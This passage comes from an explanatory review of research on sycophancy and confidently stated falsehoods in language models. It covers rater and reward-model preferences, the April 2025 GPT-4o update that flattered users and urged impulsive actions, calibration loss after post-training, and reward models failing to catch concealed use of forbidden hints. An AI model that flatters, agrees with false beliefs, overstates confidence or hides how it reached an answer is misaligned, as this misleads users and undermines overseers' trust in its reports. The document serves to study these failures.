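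Matching the user's beliefs had the largest effect, followed by an authoritative manner, while truthfulness ranked fifth. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer with even the strongest feature would win only about 56% of otherwise equal comparisons. The ranking also varied with how the analysis was done, and in some versions an authoritative manner had a larger effect than matching the user's beliefs.

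This analysis is unusually useful here because it estimates the rewards for authoritative tone and for agreement with the user from the same choices. If GPT-4's labels are sound, raters favoured authoritative answers even when those answers agreed with the user no more than the alternatives did. But GPT-4's instructions defined "authoritative" as confident, commanding or forceful, which is closer to assertiveness than to formal style. GPT-4 also labelled which answers were truthful. If it labelled confident false answers as truthful, the analysis may have attributed some of the effect of tone to truthfulness.

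In a second test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for comment. They used the reward model that had helped train Claude 2 to score corrections and persuasive answers that agreed with the user. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

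The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because a preference for tone or detail could produce the same result. One bare correction, "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", was short and hesitant and gave no reason, while the response it was compared with was long and assured. The comparison with explained corrections is a fairer test.

Crowdworkers without internet access compared answers that agreed with a user's misconception with answers that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing answers did not flatter them. When they chose one, it was more likely because they found it convincing. Raters who mistake a convincing answer for a correct one can also prefer a confident falsehood when the user has no view.

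Sharma and colleagues also measured how sycophancy changes when training or selection favours high-scoring answers. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% with an ideal judge that always ranked truthful answers highest.

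The effects on more ordinary tasks were mixed. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model more often repeated users' mistakes and slanted its feedback towards what they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

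### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

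OpenAI's automated tests looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI still completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company later promised to test for sycophancy before release and to consider blocking launches over issues such as hallucination and personality.

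Unlike the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, people who click thumbs-up are rating answers to their own messages, so their ratings plausibly reward agreement more strongly. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and it based its explanation on judgement after the event rather than on an experiment that isolated the thumbs-up reward.

The fault in the GPT-4o update was closer to excessive warmth than to an encyclopaedic tone, and other evidence links warmth to sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that when users stated false beliefs, models trained to sound warm had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the original models. Their error rates were also 6.8 points higher on the same questions without the false beliefs, so only part of the increase reflects agreement with users.

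### How preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when training on a reward model makes an assistant more sycophantic. With β as the price of drift from the original model, as in the earlier formulas, a small amount of training changes the chance of agreeing with a user's false belief by approximately

p(1 − p) × (r_agree − r_correct) / β

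Here p is the chance of agreement before training, and r_agree and r_correct are the average rewards for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the error. If agreeing answers score 0.1 higher and β is 1, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree about 1.6 percentage points more often afterward. A model that agreed 1% of the time would agree about 0.1 percentage points more often, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

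Shapira and colleagues prove the underlying result for any behaviour, so it also applies to an assured tone. It implies that rewarding either sycophancy or an assured tone can increase the other. Suppose raters care only about tone and give one point to an answer that sounds assured, and that 90% of agreeing answers sound assured but only 50% of corrections do. Agreeing answers then score 0.4 points higher on average, so training makes the assistant more sycophantic even though nobody rewarded agreement. If corrections sounded assured more often than agreeing answers did, the same reward would make the assistant less sycophantic.

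The researchers trace the difference in reward to the raters' choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, this difference depends on the average log-odds of agreeing answers beating corrections, not on how many comparisons they win. Suppose an agreeing answer has a 55% chance of winning each of nine comparisons and a 1% chance of winning a tenth. Its average log-odds are (9 × 0.20 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.28, so the reward favours correction despite the nine narrow advantages. A few errors that raters clearly recognise can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

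To measure this, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. Public reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. But the agreeing answers may also have differed from the corrections in tone, so the score differences may not be due to agreement alone.

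Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters reward agreement partly because they share the user's misconception, and conjecture that training becomes more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this conjecture but does not test it.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief. With the right penalty, this is provably the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and it would not penalize a confident false answer to someone who had expressed no belief.

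### One trait or several

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites a study in which experts consistently recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about many other behaviours. If sycophancy covers several traits, an authoritative tone could be related to only some of them.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate traits in models' internal activity. They used questions that a model answered correctly on its own, such as 18 − 12, and had a user claim either the right answer or a wrong one. In the early layers, agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one produced almost the same pattern, with a similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. Praise for the user had a distinct pattern throughout.

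The researchers then added each pattern to the model's activity to see which behaviours changed. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the pattern for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the largest side effect averaged 1 point. Side effects were larger in a smaller Llama model, where the pattern for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by up to 7.9 on average. These results are good evidence that sycophancy is not a single trait. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not look for a pattern for authoritative tone, so they do not show how closely that tone is related to sycophantic agreement or praise.

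Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, come closer to comparing confidence with sycophancy. They measured how firmly a model held an answer by its lead over a wrong alternative:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(alternative)

A model's lead for its own answer over an alternative is the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. A user's suggestion of the alternative reduces this lead, but can change the answer only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the alternative 20%, the lead is 1.1, so a suggestion that reduces it by 1.5 changes the answer. If the probabilities are 97% and 1%, the lead is 4.6, and the same suggestion leaves the answer unchanged even though it influences the model just as much.

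Post-training made 13 versions of open models much surer of their answers, but mostly changed their accuracy by only a few points. The top answer's typical lead over the runner-up became two to twenty times larger. After post-training, the models were less likely to change their answers when a suggestion came before the question, but more likely to give up a correct answer when a user objected afterwards. When a user said "I think the answer is X" and X was wrong, post-trained models adopted X in 12% to 52% of cases if the prompt came before the question, and in 61% to 100% if it came as a reply to their answer.

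Yao and colleagues conclude that "Firmness and sycophancy are different knobs." They show that the same training can make a model both surer of its answers and quicker to abandon them. However, they measured firmness as a probability, not by tone, and their main experiments used multiple-choice questions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *AssertBench* (2025) distinguishes firmness from knowledge. Most models it tested stood by their assessments more often on facts they had misjudged under neutral wording than on facts they had judged correctly.

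*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that models were already sycophantic before preference training, the stage many researchers have blamed for sycophancy. The study applied three tests of sycophancy to three families of open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On a test of social sycophancy, for example, SmolLM3 scored 41.2% as a base model, 76.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 74.2% after preference training.

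This does not entirely rule out human preferences as a cause. Yang and colleagues point out that other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and that those models had already had preference training. A new model could therefore learn to please raters by imitating an older one.

Both teams found some sycophancy in base models. The base models tested by Yang and colleagues gave up a correct answer 59% to 78% of the time, whereas those tested by Yao and colleagues mostly kept theirs when a user merely objected. The results may differ because the users in Yang and colleagues' test went on to offer justifications and citations. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model began to follow suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pre-training.

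### How the user words a belief

A model's tendency to agree also depends on how the user expresses a mistaken belief. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts and wrote a false version of each in 19 ways. For example, the user says that London "might" be the capital of France in one version, and "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London" in another. They then asked models whether London was the capital and whether Paris was. For the facts each model knew, they counted how often it sided with the user. The analysis includes the 16 of 18 models that knew enough of the facts.

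Formal wording and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive forms, along with commands ("Remember that..."), suppositions, emotional appeals and the tone people use with children. Questions, tentative claims, counterfactuals and reports of someone else's belief were the least persuasive. Explicit certainty, as in "definitely", did not stand out. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.2, acting as a tutor, gave in to authority and social pressure about 16% to 19% of the time, however confident the student sounded.

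The effect of formal wording resembles Li and colleagues' finding that models learn facts more readily from newspapers and scientific reports than from novels. The effect suggests that some apparent sycophancy comes from treating formal style as a sign of reliability, since formal wording does not show that a writer wants agreement more. This explanation does not fit the finding that a childish tone also persuades models. Models may follow commands and suppositions because they treat them as instructions. Du and colleagues used templates and yes-or-no questions, so their results do not show whether models would agree firmly or with hedges.

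Base models were generally at least as easy to persuade as their instruction-tuned versions, so a model can tend to accept what the user says even without raters who reward it. But later training can strengthen this tendency, as in Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version sided with users 18.1% more than its base version. Larger models were often harder to persuade than small ones.

### Whether authoritative falsehood is a kind of sycophancy

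Some accounts would treat authoritative falsehood as sycophancy towards raters. This fits Sharma and colleagues' definition of sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. An assistant that learned to repeat the flowing-glass story in an expert's voice because raters liked that voice would be sycophantic in this sense, even if the visitor had no view. The two failures can closely resemble each other, as when crowdworkers chose persuasive errors they had not proposed.

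But this definition makes it harder to distinguish problems with different remedies. A developer can test for sycophancy towards users by changing the user's stated belief and seeing whether the answer changes. An assistant that tells everyone the same myth would pass this test because its answer stays the same. Shapira and colleagues therefore don't count errors as sycophancy when they arise without any sign of the user's view. The broad definition also leaves out falsehoods that a model learned by predicting text or by guessing when graded against an answer key, since neither involves anyone's approval.

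One reason to distinguish authoritative falsehood from sycophancy is that models repeat common myths even when the user has given them nothing to agree with. Much authoritative falsehood also predates preference training, since base models learn common myths and expert prose from their training text. That early origin does not rule out sycophancy, however, because Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy predate preference training too.

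The evidence best supports treating confident tone and sycophancy as separate effects that the same training can strengthen. Raters in Sharma and colleagues' data favoured both agreement and authority, and in Yao and colleagues' experiments post-training made models both firmer and more willing to back down. The two effects still interact, because rewarding a confident tone can increase agreement whenever agreeing answers sound more confident than corrections. Both also have causes outside preference training, so changing what raters reward would not completely remove either.

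## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

An assistant that tells visitors, in an expert's voice, that old window glass flows could have learned to do so in any of the ways described so far. To choose between the explanations, researchers have to change the training text, the judge or the grading and see what happens to the answers. The table lists each explanation's predictions. A "plain" answer is one without hedges.

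| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Style filtering | Models trained on pages selected for style state errors in a more expert tone than models trained on unfiltered pages | The tone is the same with and without the filter |
| Truth-blind loss | A base model repeats a myth about as often as its training text does, in the tone of that text | The model rejects a consistent myth that outnumbers its correction, although no other text contradicts the myth |
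| Learned style cue | A model favours claims from formal text, and stops when formal text proves unreliable in training | The preference stays the same however reliable formal text is |
| Raters who cannot check | Raters stop preferring confident wrong answers once they know the facts | Informed raters prefer them just as strongly |
| Raters who like confidence | Raters who know the facts still prefer the plain version of an answer | The preference disappears once they know the facts |
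| Reward-model error | A reward model favours confident wording more than the raters it learned from | Both favour it equally |
| Right-or-wrong grading | Models abstain less during graded training, and more if abstaining earns credit | The scoring rule makes no difference |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, so evidence for one is rarely evidence against another. For example, Li and colleagues reversed a model's preference for newspapers over novels, which supports the learned style cue explanation but provides no evidence about raters.

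### Crossing truth with tone

In a crossed design, researchers write a true and a false answer, each plainly and with a hedge, and have a judge score all four. Suppose that a reward model gives these invented scores:

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| False | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The tone effect is the average score of the plain answers minus that of the hedged ones, or 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.6. The truth effect is the average score of the true answers minus that of the false ones, or 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. This reward model rewards truth, but it rewards a plain tone twice as much, so the plain false answer scores 0.3 higher than the hedged true one. A reward model with a tone effect of 0.3 and no truth effect would produce the same gap, so comparing only those two answers cannot distinguish between the two models.

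An ideal judge would rank the plain true answer first, followed by the hedged true one, the hedged false one and the plain false one, because an error does less harm with a warning attached. If their scores were 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the truth effect would be 0.7. The average tone effect would be zero, because hedging would lower a true answer's score by 0.3 and raise a false answer's score by the same amount. Researchers therefore need to report the tone effect separately for true and false answers.

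A model also learns different habits from the two sets of scores. If its answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score under the first set is 0.7 + 0.3q for stating the answer plainly and 0.1 + 0.3q for hedging, so plain wording scores 0.6 higher however unsure the model is. Under the ideal scores, the expected score is q for plain wording and 0.3 + 0.4q for hedging, so hedging scores higher whenever q is below 0.5.

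Testing whether the criteria reward commitment requires a fifth answer, "I don't know". If it scored less than 0.7 in the first example, even a plain answer that was certain to be wrong would beat it.

The design works only if the hedge is all that changes. Instructing models to sound cautious can change more than that. When Hosking and colleagues did so, unjustified refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a cleaner way to test AI judges, which is to take existing answers, right and wrong, and either add a phrase that strengthens the claim, add one that weakens it, or leave the answer unchanged. Fein and colleagues tested reward models in a similar way and showed that unhedged wording can score higher even when both versions are wrong.

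*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The answers varied independently in whether they were correct and whether they were marked with high or low confidence. Participants rated correct answers only slightly more accurate than incorrect ones (3.77 against 3.62, about a sixth of a standard deviation), as one would expect of people who cannot check the answers. But some participants saw confidence as a percentage or a label, separate from the answer's prose, so the experiment is only partly about tone.

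### Models before and after post-training

If post-training makes models sound too sure, a base model should be better calibrated than the assistant built from it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the best-known early source for this, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

In a multiple-choice test, a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to a single letter. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to written answers. They had a model answer each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as its confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", confidence is 70%. Across more than 650 experiments, base models of all sizes were nearly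 always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues, like Kalai and colleagues, attribute the good calibration of base models to the next-word loss, because an overconfident model could lower that loss by giving its most probable answers slightly less probability. They add that a model can make this adjustment only if it can predict its own answer before it starts to write. Their theory therefore does not predict good calibration after long reasoning, and base models did become underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems before answering. The theory also does not predict good calibration in models trained on preferences or grades. Among three related versions of the open model Mistral-7B, the base and supervised fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but the version that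 had also been through direct preference optimisation clearly was not.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters through the stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training process. They asked it 22,267 short factual questions at each stage and counted an answer as near-certain if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%.

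| After this stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| Preference optimisation | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Graded reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Near-certain errors rose from 63 to 852. Near-certain right answers also became almost four times as common, so much of the change is a general rise in confidence, but errors grew faster. The last row is less alarming than it looks, because 95% is an average per token. A three-token answer at that threshold has an overall probability of only 0.95³, or about 86%. The final model was therefore overconfident on these answers by less than 13 points, and perhaps by much less. The paper also gives different error counts for the same base model in other comparisons (38 and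 23 instead of 63), so the exact multiples are uncertain.

Answer length can distort such figures. In a second series of models, based on Mistral-7B, near-certain errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model had also started to answer in whole sentences, which can be worded in many ways, and this lowers the average probability of their tokens. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured how widely the model spread its probability across possible first tokens, and found that the spread narrowed at every stage in both series. This measure is also imperfect, because a model that always opens with "The" would concentrate its probability on one token without being any surer of the fact.

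All these figures concern the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which can be high even when its wording is hedged. For example, a model can write "I think it's" and then assign 97% probability to the city it names. Leng and colleagues found that the confidence models state as a number changes in the same direction after preference training.

### What such comparisons leave open

A finished assistant differs from its base model in the examples it imitated, the preferences and grades it trained on, and the conversational format it uses. The format alone affects how confident the model is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Huang and colleagues found that removing the chat format reduced near-certain errors, but the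 assistants still made several times as many as the base models.

Measuring a model after every training stage helps, but each stage changes both the data and the training method. Two teams held more of these factors constant. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes training one small Qwen3 model in three ways on the same data. Its calibration error was 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, and preference optimisation produced a pattern similar to reinforcement learning. However, the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and its calibration error was slightly above 0.135. The experiment therefore shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration, but it does not show that rewards damaged it.

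*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) also compares models that share a starting point and a set of mathematics problems. Before they began to reason, the model trained by imitation estimated a problem's difficulty about as well as chance (0.53, where chance is 0.5), and the model trained by reinforcement learning did worse than chance (0.32). The models still differed in more than training method, because the first learned from a larger model's solutions and the second from its own attempts.

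Preference training can also make a model hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts hedging phrases on one benchmark before and after LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, was trained on preferences derived from an AI judge's ratings. "Appears to be" and similar phrases rose from 649 to 1,252, and "seems to be" from 82 to 315. The paper attributes the increase to the judge's preference for such phrases. If so, preference optimisation has no built-in bias against hedges, and whether it adds or removes them depends on whose preferences the developers use. The counts do not show whether the new hedges marked the doubtful claims.

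### What models represent and what they write

An assistant's internal activity or its probabilities often differ between its right and wrong answers, but its wording reflects little of this difference. There would be no difference if the assistant sounded sure of false answers because it had no information that they were doubtful.

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. These hedges would have helped a reader little, because 36% of hedged answers were right and 40% of unhedged answers were wrong. Models hedged their wrong answers about as often when a question left out something essential, such as which person it was about, as when the question was complete.

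*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a gap between a small Qwen model's stated and internal confidence. As researchers degraded the images shown to the model, its stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even in one where it was right only 22% of the time. Its internal confidence would have ranked a right answer above a wrong one 82% to 99% of the time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises similar findings for text models and calls the problem a "readout failure", meaning that the internal signal exists but the model's stated confidence does not reflect it.

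The gap does not always appear. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that one model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well, scoring about 0.88 on the same kind of scale, although the model made few errors to test this on.

A gap of this kind is evidence that ignorance isn't the whole explanation. It points to post-training because models learn how an assistant talks at that stage, and because base models' answers, sampled many times, vary about as much as their accuracy warrants. Studies of models' internal activity add some support. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded models' average activity as they read simple true statements, such as which country a city is in, and subtracted the average for false ones. The resulting "truthfulness direction" was very similar before and after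 post-training, and the places where the models stored facts hardly moved. If post-training leaves this knowledge mostly intact, a change in how sure the assistant sounds is more likely to be a change in expression than in knowledge.

But next-word prediction could have produced the same gap. A base model can be unsure between two answers and still state each one flatly, as the example with equal numbers of true and false statements showed. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tracked a classical Chinese language model at seven points in training. A measure of its factual knowledge rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while its expressions of uncertainty on unfamiliar material fluctuated between about 2% and 8% with no upward trend. The tracking set had only three items, so this result is little more than an illustration.

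A model would not learn a simple link between hedges and doubt from human writing. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and strengthen claims to persuade. People use "possible" for anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. Even if a model imitated this usage perfectly, readers would struggle to tell from its wording how confident it was.

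The evidence therefore rules out ignorance as the cause more firmly than it identifies which training stage is responsible. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces overstated confidence to a small set of components that respond little to whether an answer is correct, but it examined only instruction-tuned models. It proposes comparing base, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions as a next step.

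### How probes and hedges can mislead

A probe trained to recognise true statements may have learned some other feature that distinguishes them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes training a second classifier on the wording alone as a control. On most collections of true and false statements, wording predicts truth hardly better than chance, so probes that do well there are using more than wording. For instance, probes trained on comparisons of numbers reached 97% on Spanish translations, where wording alone reached 49%. Yet a probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones was right only 7% of the time in a model with 13 billion parameters, and 55% of the time in one with 70 billion.

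Negation causes similar problems. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on some early layers classified plain facts almost perfectly but marked true statements containing "not" as false and false ones as true. These errors disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who chose an early layer and tested only plain statements would miss them. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues more broadly that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance.

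Even a sound probe may not transfer to the kind of falsehood at issue. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one of several kinds of truth in a Llama model also worked on the others, but missed sycophantic lies. The probes transferred better in base models than in post-trained ones, so post-training seems to change some of how models represent truth, even though Du, Li and colleagues found that representations of simple facts stayed stable.

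Researchers can also measure a signal that the model never uses when choosing its words. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that measures of internal confidence are only proxies and that most comparisons between internal and linguistic confidence are correlational. Agreement between repeated answers is also a fragile proxy. When given misleading context, Xu and colleagues' model often got facts wrong that it had previously gotten right 30 times out of 30.

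Hedges are not a consistent measure of confidence either. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often seven models were right when they used a given phrase, such as "fairly certain". These rates predicted accuracy on new questions from the same dataset with an average error of about 8 percentage points, but the error was about 18 points on other datasets. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) compared hedges with the consistency of a model's answers instead of their accuracy. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 within a task and 0.26 across tasks.

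Liu and Cohan also ranked each model's hedges by the confidence behind them. The rankings appeared stable across tasks only when they included answers without a hedge. When those answers were removed, the correlation for one Qwen model fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Most of the models thus distinguished hedging from not hedging much more reliably than they distinguished "probably" from "possibly". Researchers who pool several subjects, or assign each hedge a fixed probability, may therefore mistake a change in what a hedge means for a failure to report doubt.

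### Giving the judge the missing information

To test whether a rater or reward model favoured a confident error because it lacked information, researchers can supply that information and see whether the preference persists. Probes can show what a model represents, but not the reason for this preference.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, did this with reward models, though for a different kind of falsehood. They gave a Llama model mathematics problems along with a "book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. The reward model gave low scores to right answers that admitted using the book and high scores to right answers that did not mention it. Because the reward model could not detect unmentioned use of the book, the Llama model could get the highest scores by using the book without saying so. In a second task, the Llama model had to fill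 in a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about professions.

The researchers removed the solution, or the profession, from the prompt and asked again to find out what an answer had relied on. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original reply disclosing its use of the forbidden information. They then used the reward model to choose the better and worse replies for preference training. The table shows the share of explanations that concealed such use, taking the majority result over 16 attempts with the larger of two reward models.

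| Training | Mathematics with solutions | Pronouns and professions |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| Reward model told whenever the answer changed | 34.6% | 11.1% |
| Reward model told only when the answer changed to or from the one the cue favoured | 34.3% | 15.2% |

More exactly, the admission in the last row appeared only if the original answer matched the cue and the new one did not. Across both reward models and two ways of generating answers, the extra information reduced concealment in 14 of 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were in mathematics, where the table also shows concealment staying above its starting level.

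This supports the idea that a judge can reward falsehood because it lacks information. The reward model already penalised breaking the rule and needed only information about when that had happened. But the experiment applies to the flowing-glass answer only by analogy, because the falsehoods were about how the assistant had reached its answer, and nobody varied the tone.

Experiments with people come closer to telling the explanations apart. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that raters given search results and evidence judged answers more accurately than unaided raters, and showed no sign of over-relying on the help. The improvement was no longer statistically significant when researchers paid a bonus for correct ratings. Still, the improvement is what we would expect if raters prefer truth but lack the means to check it.

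In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to the turns they knew an AI partner had gotten wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed (79% and 74%). When the AI chose where to hedge, acceptance didn't change significantly for either wrong or correct turns. As in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people used hedges as information, but they couldn't tell a well-placed hedge from a misplaced one.

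Raters could also wait to see how the advice turned out. A shopper who has received the product, for example, knows whether it has the promised feature. *RLHS* (2025) proves that, under a standard model of how people choose, the more of the consequences raters see, the closer their preferences come to those of a rater who sees them all. The proof assumes that raters care about the outcome, so it does not cover raters who simply like a confident tone.

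Some people choose falsehoods that they can recognise. In an experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 273 of 400 people preferred a false answer to a true but uninformative one. The researchers then asked those 273 whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true, and 85% answered correctly. This counts against the view that raters choose false answers only because they cannot check them. But the question came after the choice, so some may not have thought about truth until then. They may also have been attracted by the answer's information rather than its tone.

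### Experiments that nobody appears to have run

The most direct way to test the two explanations about raters is to tell people which answers are true and then vary only the tone. Searches found no study that does this. One group of raters would compare plain and hedged versions of the same answers without help, and another would do so after reading a verified explanation. Half of the answers should be false, because an informed rater has a good reason to prefer the plain version only when the answer is true.

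The results could also show how much each explanation contributes. Suppose uninformed raters choose the plain version of a false answer 70% of the time, and informed raters choose it 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to leads of 0.85 and 0.20 points. Roughly a quarter of the preference would then remain when raters know the facts, and the rest would come from raters being unable to check the answer.

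A second experiment would track hedging through post-training while changing one component at a time. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) provides a template. It measured sycophantic agreement in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after each stage and found that the rate more than doubled with preference optimisation. The researchers then repeated that stage using only parts of its data. Training on pairs that compared a large model's answers with a small model's produced more sycophancy than training on pairs chosen by a GPT judge.

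A search found no equivalent study of hedging in text models. Such a study would need the crossed set of answers at every stage, along with questions the model cannot answer. Researchers could train copies of one fine-tuned model on preferences from hurried raters, informed raters and an AI judge, then train each copy further on graded questions, once with credit for abstaining and once without. If hedges on wrong answers disappeared only after training on the hurried raters' choices, the likely cause would be that those raters could not check the answers. If they disappeared with informed raters too, a preference for confident answers would be more likely. If only abstentions disappeared, and only when they earned no credit, the likely cause would be the grading.

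Neither experiment would test the filters, which act before fine-tuning. To test them, researchers would have to train some base models from scratch on filtered pages and others on unfiltered pages about the same subjects, give them all identical post-training, and compare the wording of their errors. The filtering studies described earlier measured exam scores and how well models predicted text, but not the tone of wrong answers.
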